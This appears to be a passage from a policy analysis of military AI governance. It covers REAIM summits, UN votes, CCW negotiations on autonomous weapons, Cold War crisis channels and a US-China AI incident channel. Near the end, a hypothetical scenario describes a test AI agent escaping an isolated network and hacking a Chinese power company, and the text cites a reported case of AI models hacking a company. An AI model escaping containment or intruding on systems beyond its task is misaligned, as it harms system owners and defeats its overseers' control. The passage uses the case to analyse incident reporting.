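| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The first two totals come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Reports of the third total, for the Spanish summit, vary. On 5 February, the last day of the summit, 35 of the 85 states attending signed the document. Three weeks later, RSIS put the count at 40. An undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. These figures are consistent if ten governments signed after the summit, perhaps because they needed approval at home. Even the latest total is well below Seoul's.

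France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on the Spanish list. Ukraine is on it too, which suggests that a government at war did not expect the principles to constrain its forces much.

Accounts of what China endorsed in 2023 appear to conflict. RSIS reports that both China and the United States endorsed the Call to Action, while a Reuters report in Dawn describes the earlier pledges as excluding China. But the only document the Reuters report names is the 2024 Blueprint, which China did decline to endorse, so Reuters probably confused the two summits. China therefore supported the first and vaguest document but neither of the later ones.

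The Reuters report includes no official explanation from Washington or Beijing for staying out in 2026. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. The American explanation of a UN vote three months earlier, described below, is a better guide to Washington's thinking than either remark, but China's reasons are harder to infer.

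The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to accept them. Taken strictly, the term implies that better information about rivals would not change any government's decision. That seems too pessimistic for much of the document. Testing a weapon and training its operators help an army whatever its enemies do, because they make it less likely to hit the wrong target. The dilemma applies more to rules that slow an army down, such as a limit on how many targets an officer may approve in an hour.

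### What the summit left out

The Dutch government had set up an expert body at the first summit, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which published its report in September 2025. RSIS compares its five main recommendations with the document that states endorsed in Spain. Two survived. States accepted that ethical principles and international law should guide military AI, and that national policies should guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. They left out the other three:

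- a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help countries build their abilities

RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states did not want conditions on their arsenals and that governments were wary of paying for new bodies. Both explanations are plausible. All three omitted recommendations would have required states to act together, unlike the two that survived.

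### Votes in the UN General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Its resolutions on military AI do not bind states. The first, in 2024, encouraged countries to address the opportunities and dangers of military AI at every level from national to global. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it.

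A year later the United States changed sides and opposed the 2025 resolution in committee, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to Klare. United Nations records show that the full Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5. The American delegation argued that the text risked leading to a system of global governance with "centralized control over a critical technology". This objection concerned what might follow from the resolution, whose main practical result was a three-day meeting.

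The Assembly adopted a separate resolution on nuclear command systems in December 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over these systems, including any that use AI. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

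Britain, France and the United States had already stated in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and American and Chinese leaders have since endorsed the principle together. These votes therefore don't show that nuclear-armed governments want machines to launch their missiles. These governments have resisted letting other countries set terms for their nuclear forces, even terms that match their own policy. An international rule would also invite questions about how their command systems work, which is among the most closely guarded secrets of any state.

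The UN secretary-general's first report on military AI also came out in 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The Geneva meeting of June 2026 was meant to discuss the report's conclusions. The United States did not attend. Participants discussed measures ranging from a ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and Russia's representative opposed anything binding. The participants agreed on little except that more consultation would be useful.

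In the latest vote, on 30 October 2026, 171 states in the First Committee supported a third Dutch and South Korean resolution. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, the South Korean government site Korea.net reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). This might restore part of the permanent dialogue that states left out in Spain. Separate talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons ended in November with no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

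### Whether voluntary principles change what armies do

A voluntary principle is most likely to change conduct through ordinary administration. A defence ministry endorses it and writes it into an internal directive, and officials then refuse to buy or field a system until someone has tested it and trained its users. Evidence of this would include a rule that a country adopted after endorsing a principle and would not have adopted otherwise, and ideally a weapon that the rule delayed or changed.

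There is little evidence that international standards have changed how countries use military AI. The American directive on autonomous weapons came more than a decade before the Political Declaration, and the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI in 2020. The declaration therefore did more to offer American practice to other countries than to change it. The evidence from Britain is somewhat stronger. Its Ministry of Defence issued detailed instructions on making military AI dependable in November 2024, after the first two REAIM summits. But these instructions implemented a British policy from 2022, so Britain might well have written them anyway.

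A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. Although this duty is binding, only a minority of the parties are known to have a regular procedure for carrying it out. A voluntary request for legal reviews of military AI will probably not achieve wider compliance by itself.

The principles may have more effect on countries that are only starting to write their policies. Kenya hosted regional consultations for Africa in 2024 and 2025, and UNIDIR (2026) credits them with making an international debate relevant to particular regions and countries. UNIDIR has also collected existing national policies and asked which kinds of assurance matter most to buyers of different military AI systems. It and the UN human rights office have published voluntary guidelines for companies that supply these systems. A ministry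 with no rules can copy from this material, but none of it yet shows that any army tests its systems more thoroughly as a result.

Before the Spanish summit, HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, held a workshop on applying a common management tool to military AI (HCSS, 2026). For each stage in a system's life, the tool records who does the work, who is accountable for it, whom they must consult and whom they must inform. If an officer has to approve targets in a hurry, the chart might show that the supplier is accountable for the software's error rate and the officer for each approval, but that nobody is accountable for how many targets the officer receives in an hour. A ministry could assign that responsibility without a treaty.

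American policy shows how easily a government can abandon a voluntary position. The United States endorsed the REAIM documents of 2023 and 2024 and voted for the first UN resolution. It then voted against the second resolution, did not endorse the third REAIM document and missed the Geneva meeting, none of which broke a legal obligation. American forces may still follow their earlier testing and training rules, because those never depended on international support.

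Other countries have few ways to find out whether a government has a working system for reviewing its weapons. Armed forces usually keep weapons reviews and test results secret, since both can reveal how a weapon fails. They could more safely publish who conducts a review, which questions it must answer, who can stop a purchase and how often anyone has done so. This would let other countries see whether the review system works, though they would still have to trust the government's account of any particular weapon.

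## Binding rules on autonomous weapons and the consensus requirement

Governments can easily abandon voluntary principles, so many want a treaty on autonomous weapons that would create legal consequences for backing out.

A rule is binding in international law if states have a legal duty to follow it, and most such duties come from treaties. Governments agree on a text and sign it, and each one then ratifies it, usually with its parliament's approval. Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it enters into force among them. A state that breaks it must stop the violation and make reparation to the other parties for any harm, though often no court can order it to do so. States that do not join have no duties under the treaty, but they may have duties under customary law, which develops when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

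### How the CCW adds a protocol

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from 1980 with 128 parties. Most of its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each party chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two. Adding a protocol usually takes four steps:

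1. The parties agree on a mandate, which tells a group of government experts what to draft.
2. The group agrees on a text.
3. The parties adopt the text as a protocol.
4. The protocol enters into force six months after 20 states accept it, and binds only the states that do.

The parties take the first three steps by consensus, so a proposal fails if one state objects. A state can therefore block a protocol that would not have bound it.

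The parties have sometimes reached agreement under the consensus rule. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. Agreement on autonomous weapons is harder because several of the strongest military powers are already developing them.

### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

The CCW's parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023, they asked an expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group could draft the contents of a possible treaty, but it could not assume that the instrument would be a treaty.

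GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), the expert group's draft, would bar states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It would also bar them from using a weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as that law requires. States could keep a few unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

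All other autonomous weapons would remain legal under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, the draft advises states to:

- limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that someone can switch it off in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
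- test it in realistic conditions and train its users
- guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily

Under the draft, a drone that searches for armoured vehicles and attacks the ones it finds could spend an hour over an empty desert, where its users can probably predict what it will hit, but not a week over a crowded city, where they probably can't. An inspector couldn't tell from examining the drone which mission its owner planned. The draft doesn't provide for inspectors anyway. It only encourages states to share how they conduct legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

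### What remains disputed

States disagree about whether the prohibitions would change anything, since existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Turkey told the group in September 2026 that the draft elements created no new obligations and should not become the basis of a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on autonomous weapons that target people. The second ban would go beyond existing law, which does not forbid using such a weapon against a correctly identified enemy soldier.

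The definition is also contested. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that want to keep the word "lethal", while Brazil, Mexico, Switzerland and others consider it unnecessary. The December draft keeps the word but also covers weapons that only damage objects or injure people. In September the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. A naval gun with an automatic mode would therefore count even if its crew usually aimed it by hand. A drone sent to find any tank in an area would also count, but one sent against a specific formation its users had already identified might not.

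The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after removing several safeguards. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an article for China's state news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post account of the last day. In a closed meeting, American and Russian diplomats pushed the group to delete requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics when using them, and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

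Xinhua has an interest in embarrassing the United States, but other governments' complaints support much of this account. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's objection that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control.

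The United States was rewriting its own directive on autonomous weapons at the time. According to Tan, several provisions of the 2023 version resembled the safeguards that American diplomats had helped to delete. The US government may have wanted to avoid accepting internationally the kind of provisions it was about to drop from its own directive, but it had not published the new version by late September.

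### Why Russia and the United States resisted

At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that existing humanitarian law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it.

The American statement was more about timing and method. The United States said that the experts needed several more years and more meetings each year, partly to work out how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. It also proposed that states voluntarily share information about their practices to build confidence in the meantime. The statement gave no reason for rejecting a binding treaty in principle, but Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States favoured voluntary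 norms over immediate treaty prohibitions at the November conference.

The case for new rules is that existing law was written for human decisions. It requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from soldiers, for example, but does not specify how long a machine may search for targets before a person must check on it. Under Russia's position, each state would answer such questions for itself.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

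Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) brought the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate, including 66 parties to the CCW. Midway through the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This broader category probably includes some states with doubts.

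The conference began with a dispute over observers' right to speak. Russia had complained in September about "politicized" accusations from observers and denied that the rules gave them an automatic right to take the floor. On 16 November it blocked the agenda. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes the disruption that followed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts how the seven states' proposal got weaker with almost every draft after the dispute ended.

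| Time | Wording under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear aim and a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both main words in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where appropriate" | Mostly a restatement of existing law |
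| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption | No promise of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal status left open, but still the two-part approach |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No commitment to negotiate or to prohibit anything |

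Løvold reports that Russia objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold's organisation, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account rests on what delegates told him about closed meetings. He accuses the United States of helping to weaken the text, but does not say which of the final changes it demanded. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces in part a Swissinfo report that names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate for a binding ban.

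The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it seems. In 2019, on a Russian initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding treaty five years later. But that mandate named a convention from the start, so losing the word "protocol" was probably the greater setback for the seven states.

The expert group has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument and recommend what form it should take. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) notes that the rules could be binding or optional. The mandate also doesn't settle whether the instrument will prohibit any weapons or how much human control it will require. Even if the group agrees on all this, the parties must adopt the result by consensus, so Russia and the United States will have another chance to block a protocol.

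The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss have a point, since the new mandate covers an instrument and the previous one covered only "elements" of one, but this is a small advance for three years' work.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Governments have twice responded to a deadlock in the CCW by making a treaty elsewhere. The Ottawa process produced a ban on anti-personnel mines, and the Oslo process produced a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

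| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Setback in the CCW | In 1996 the parties restricted mines without banning them | In 2006 the parties could not agree to negotiate a ban |
| Launch and signing | October 1996 to December 1997 | February 2007 to December 2008 |
| Decisions at the final talks | Two-thirds majority if general agreement failed | Two-thirds majority if general agreement failed |
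| What members give up | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer |
| Deadlines for members | Destroy stocks in 4 years, clear land in 10 | Destroy stocks in 8 years, clear land in 10 |
| States signing at the opening | 122 | 94 |
| Entry into force | 1999 | 2010 |

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, started the Ottawa process by inviting governments to return in little more than a year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. The organisers could move quickly because the participating states already wanted a ban. In the final talks, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other states refused, so the United States stayed out of the treaty, which it could have blocked under the CCW's consensus rule.

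China, Russia and the United States have not joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the bans still had some effect on non-members. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen have kept the option to produce them. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, said it would stop making them, partly because the political climate made it hard to get approval for exports.

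War weakened this restraint. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) attributes these withdrawals to Russian threats. Ukraine, still a member, said in 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension.

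The consensus rule can also block a weak treaty. In 2011 the United States and other major users of cluster munitions backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only some of these weapons. Dozens of states, many of them members of the stricter treaty, objected because they feared the protocol would make the rest seem acceptable.

States could also take a text negotiated under a consensus rule and adopt it by vote in another forum. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. A few days later, the General Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority. This route would require a finished text on autonomous weapons, which the expert group may not have before 2028.

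### The case for a treaty without the major military powers

Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. The argument for doing so without the major military powers has five premises:

1. The major powers will prevent strong rules in the CCW.
2. A separate treaty would change what its members do.
3. It would also restrain some states that stayed out.
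4. Methods that worked for mines and cluster munitions would work for autonomous weapons.
5. The benefits would exceed the costs to members' defence and to diplomacy with the major powers.

The November conference is good evidence that the major powers will block strong rules. There is little reason to expect even a modest binding rule by 2028, because Russia has said it sees no need for any new restriction. Governments can change their minds, however, and a modest rule binding Russia and the United States might protect more civilians than a strict one binding Ireland and New Zealand.

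Treaties change what their members do. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and they are unlikely to have done so as quickly without a deadline. Critics reply that states tend to join the treaties that require the least change from them. This is a serious problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Of the seven states behind the November proposal, only Belgium belongs to NATO, and few of the others seem likely to use drones to hunt for targets in foreign cities.

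The effect on states that don't join a treaty is harder to judge. Stigma and lost export markets discouraged some production of mines and cluster munitions, but governments abandoned that restraint when they thought they needed the weapons. Russia's conduct in Geneva is slight evidence that it expected a treaty to affect it even if it didn't join. It could have let the others adopt a protocol and stayed out, but it fought over single words until 3:30 in the morning. It may, however, only have wanted to protect its veto.

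The comparison with mines is the weakest part of the argument. A government can count its mines and blow them up in front of witnesses, whereas autonomy may be a software setting on a drone that also works under human control. A treaty member could remove the setting before an inspection and restore it afterwards, and it would have good military reasons to keep its code secret. Turkey has already insisted that the group's report must not require states to share source code or training data. Supporters can answer that a treaty could regulate missions instead of weapons, for example by requiring commanders to set and record limits on area and duration. Investigators could examine those records after an unlawful attack, but only if the state let them.

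The withdrawals from the mine treaty show that states near a powerful non-member may find the military disadvantages of a ban too great. Rules that left most autonomous weapons legal would restrict members less than a complete ban. A navy, for example, could keep its automatic guns. Even some supporters of a treaty worry about moving the talks out of the CCW. South Africa, which wants the CCW to negotiate binding rules, has warned that the move could deepen divisions. But the CCW continued its work after earlier negotiations moved elsewhere. Six years after the mine ban, its parties agreed on a protocol requiring states to help clear unexploded weapons after a war, and Russia and the United States joined it.

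## Confidence-building measures and incident channels

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. They are easier to agree on than binding rules because they require less of states.

Arms control sets limits, so each side wants proof that the other is respecting them. A hotline does not limit any capability, so there is nothing to inspect. Lonergan argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the AI incident channel China and the United States announced in September 2026 is this kind of measure. It would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

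Lonergan describes confidence-building measures as non-binding, which fits the AI channel. The two main Cold War precedents were formal agreements, but they governed messages between the superpowers and behaviour at sea, and did not limit their arsenals.

### How a message can stop an accident from looking like an attack

A government that detects something alarming often has to act before it knows the cause. If it suspects an attack, it may put its forces on alert or cut off foreign networks. A rival that is unaware anything has gone wrong may mistake these precautions for preparations for war and respond with precautions of its own.

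A message can interrupt this if it arrives before the other government has settled on an explanation. On 8 June 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the scene, and Soviet commanders could have taken this for an American attack on Egypt, which the Soviet Union supported. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. Johnson revealed little by sending the message, because Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could watch the aircraft.

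### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering a way out. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct communications link. Each had to keep its end working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The memorandum reserved the link for emergencies, but it did not define an emergency or require either government to send messages.

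The hotline opened that August as a pair of teleprinter circuits. The designers chose text over voice to give leaders time to think and translators time to work. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Operators encrypted each message with a tape of random characters that they used only once, so neither country had to reveal its more sensitive codes to the other.

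The leaders exchanged about 20 messages over the hotline during the 1967 war, and their successors used it in later crises, including the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Some messages were threats. Two days after the attack on the *Liberty*, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria. The hotline carried messages quickly and leaders took them seriously, but these exchanges aren't evidence that it prevented a war, since neither side wanted to fight the other over the Middle East and both had other ways to communicate.

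### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. Under the agreement that the two countries signed in May 1972, their crews had to:

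- stay far enough from the ships they were watching to avoid a collision
- refrain from simulating attacks, for example by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships
- signal their intentions in an agreed code
- warn mariners, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that would endanger ships or aircraft

After an incident, each navy gave its account to the other's naval attaché, and officers from both sides met every year to review the complaints. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships, although Soviet negotiators had wanted one. It also largely excluded submerged submarines, so neither navy had to discuss movements it kept secret.

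The evidence of success is better for the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement than for the hotline. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Warmer relations in 1972 could explain some of the improvement, but the navies kept using the agreement in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again.

The agreement did less to prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had entered Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea. The Soviet captains knew what the Americans were doing and wanted them to leave. The rules for military encounters that China and the United States agreed in 2014 have a similar limitation. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China objects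 to the American patrols themselves, so clearer signals between pilots would not resolve the dispute.

### What China and the United States have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision and provides no way to verify that either country complies, but it is clear, and the White House published it.

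Under President Donald Trump, the US and China agreed to new AI talks after a summit in Beijing in May 2026. As of July, they had announced few details (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The US left chip export controls out of the proposal, and China had not answered it by the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

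China's commerce ministry called this meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held talks in Geneva two years earlier, so this was presumably only the first under their trade consultations.

Xi visited Washington later that week, and each government then published its own list of results, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

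| Subject | American written account | Chinese written account | What officials said aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next in November | Bessent expected it to cover testing before release and human judgment |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Bessent described it as a way to report serious incidents |
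| New limits on AI (September) | None | None | Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" |
| People in military decisions (November) | No agreement recorded | Xi called for AI to stay under human control | Bessent said that both leaders had agreed on it |

The September texts are similar in substance. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two passages, and the main difference is that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this name, but the Chinese text still says "AI". Berkowitz adds that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what a notice would contain.

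Trump and Xi sounded further apart in their public remarks than in their documents. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that China shared his wish to leave AI alone. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi's remarks were compatible with Trump's position only because Xi proposed no rule.

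The spoken and written accounts differed more in November. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian edition of China's account, reports that Xi called for human control but doesn't mention weapons or any agreement by Trump. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" military actions. The second wording would allow a drone to choose and attack a single vehicle by itself. Both wordings could permit an officer to approve targets too quickly to check them, because he would still be involved. Unless the two governments publish an agreed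 text, neither can hold the other to the stricter reading.

Accounts of new limits are even less detailed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, does not explain what the guardrails are. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared on the same day. Both could be right if Trump was willing to accept some arrangement with China but not a global regulator.

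### Whether the November dialogue took place

The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but there is no clear public evidence that officials held the separate dialogue planned for November. On 10 November Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. Five days after the summit, a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session as due in November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the session.

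The Chinese side appears to have wanted a detailed discussion. A participant in the September negotiations told 玉渊谭天, a state-media commentary outlet, that time had been short and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the outlet wrote that they needed to define a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail. It also wanted consequences for a side that failed to report. Penalties would bring this confidence-building measure closer to an enforceable duty, and each country would then need a way to discover incidents the other had hidden. Neither government has published answers to these questions.

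### A breach, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent overnight on a network that should have no link to the internet. The agent finds a way out and, still pursuing its task, breaks into the servers of a Chinese electricity company. This is plausible, since OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

At three in the morning, Chinese engineers find an intruder working from rented computers in the United States. It could be an accident, an American intelligence operation or a criminal in a third country. The notice that would help them has to travel a long way:

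1. The company discovers that its agent has escaped, stops it and saves the records.
2. It alerts a designated US office, which checks that no American agency was behind the intrusion.
3. The US office sends a notice to its Chinese counterpart.
4. The Chinese office alerts the electricity company and anyone who might order a response, including the armed forces.

The first step differs most from the Cold War. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, but a government may not know about an escaped agent until a private company reports it. A duty on governments to notify each other would therefore be useful only if companies already had to report such escapes immediately.

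The last step could also fail. The AI channel grew out of talks between economic officials, while the Chinese and US armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. In September, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement announcing that memorandum as light on details. A notice left overnight in an economic official's inbox would be too late for a commander who has to decide at 4 a.m.

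A sensible rule would require two notices. The first would go out within an hour of the company confirming the breach, even if much remained unknown, and a fuller account could follow within three days. The contents would differ in how easily China could check them and how much they would expose.

| Information | How China could check it | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Times and internet addresses | Compare them with the electricity company's records | Very little |
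| Whether the agent has stopped | Watch for further activity | Very little |
| Files it copied or changed | Examine the servers | To Americans, what the Chinese engineers had missed |
| The weakness it used to get in | Reproduce the break-in | A method that would work on other networks |
| Who ran it, and why | Ask for company records, which someone could forge | Commercial secrets and possibly the model's abilities |

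The first two items belong in the first notice because they help stop the damage and China can test them immediately. Whether the breach was an accident is the most important question and the hardest to check.

A notice can still be useful evidence. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 40% chance that the breach was an attack. They expect the United States to report a real accident promptly 90% of the time, and to disguise an attack with a false notice 20% of the time. When a notice arrives, their estimate of the chance of an attack falls to 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 13%. If they expected a false notice after 90% of attacks, their estimate would stay at 40%.

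Hearing nothing through the channel is also evidence of an attack. With the original numbers, silence raises the estimated chance of an attack to about 84%, but if companies notice only half of their accidents in time, it should raise the estimate only to about 52%. A government that overestimates how closely foreign companies watch their agents could therefore become more suspicious because a channel exists. The two countries could reduce this danger by letting the victim ask first and requiring the other side to search for the source and reply by a fixed time.

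### Unanswered calls, false notices and missing limits

China has left American calls unanswered during crises. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador could not reach Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Some Chinese strategists think crisis lines would encourage the United States to operate closer to China, much as seat belts might encourage a driver to speed.

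This is a serious objection to any channel that depends on a conversation, but it has less force against written notices. A minister can show anger by refusing a call, but a duty office can read a message without making a political gesture. After an AI accident, the country at fault also has a strong interest in being heard. Regular test messages and joint exercises would show whether anyone was reading the notices.

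Deception is harder to prevent. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter publicly called false. The lie did little harm because the invasion was obvious, but the purpose of a network breach may stay hidden for months. Governments should therefore use notices to help interpret their own evidence, not as a substitute for investigation or defences.

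Governments can also use talks to gather intelligence. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue helps the United States understand China's vulnerabilities, and that she mentioned exploiting them. Chinese officials can presumably see the same opportunity to learn about American vulnerabilities. Both sides therefore have reason to keep notices short and to leave out the weakness that let an agent in, unless others urgently need to fix it.

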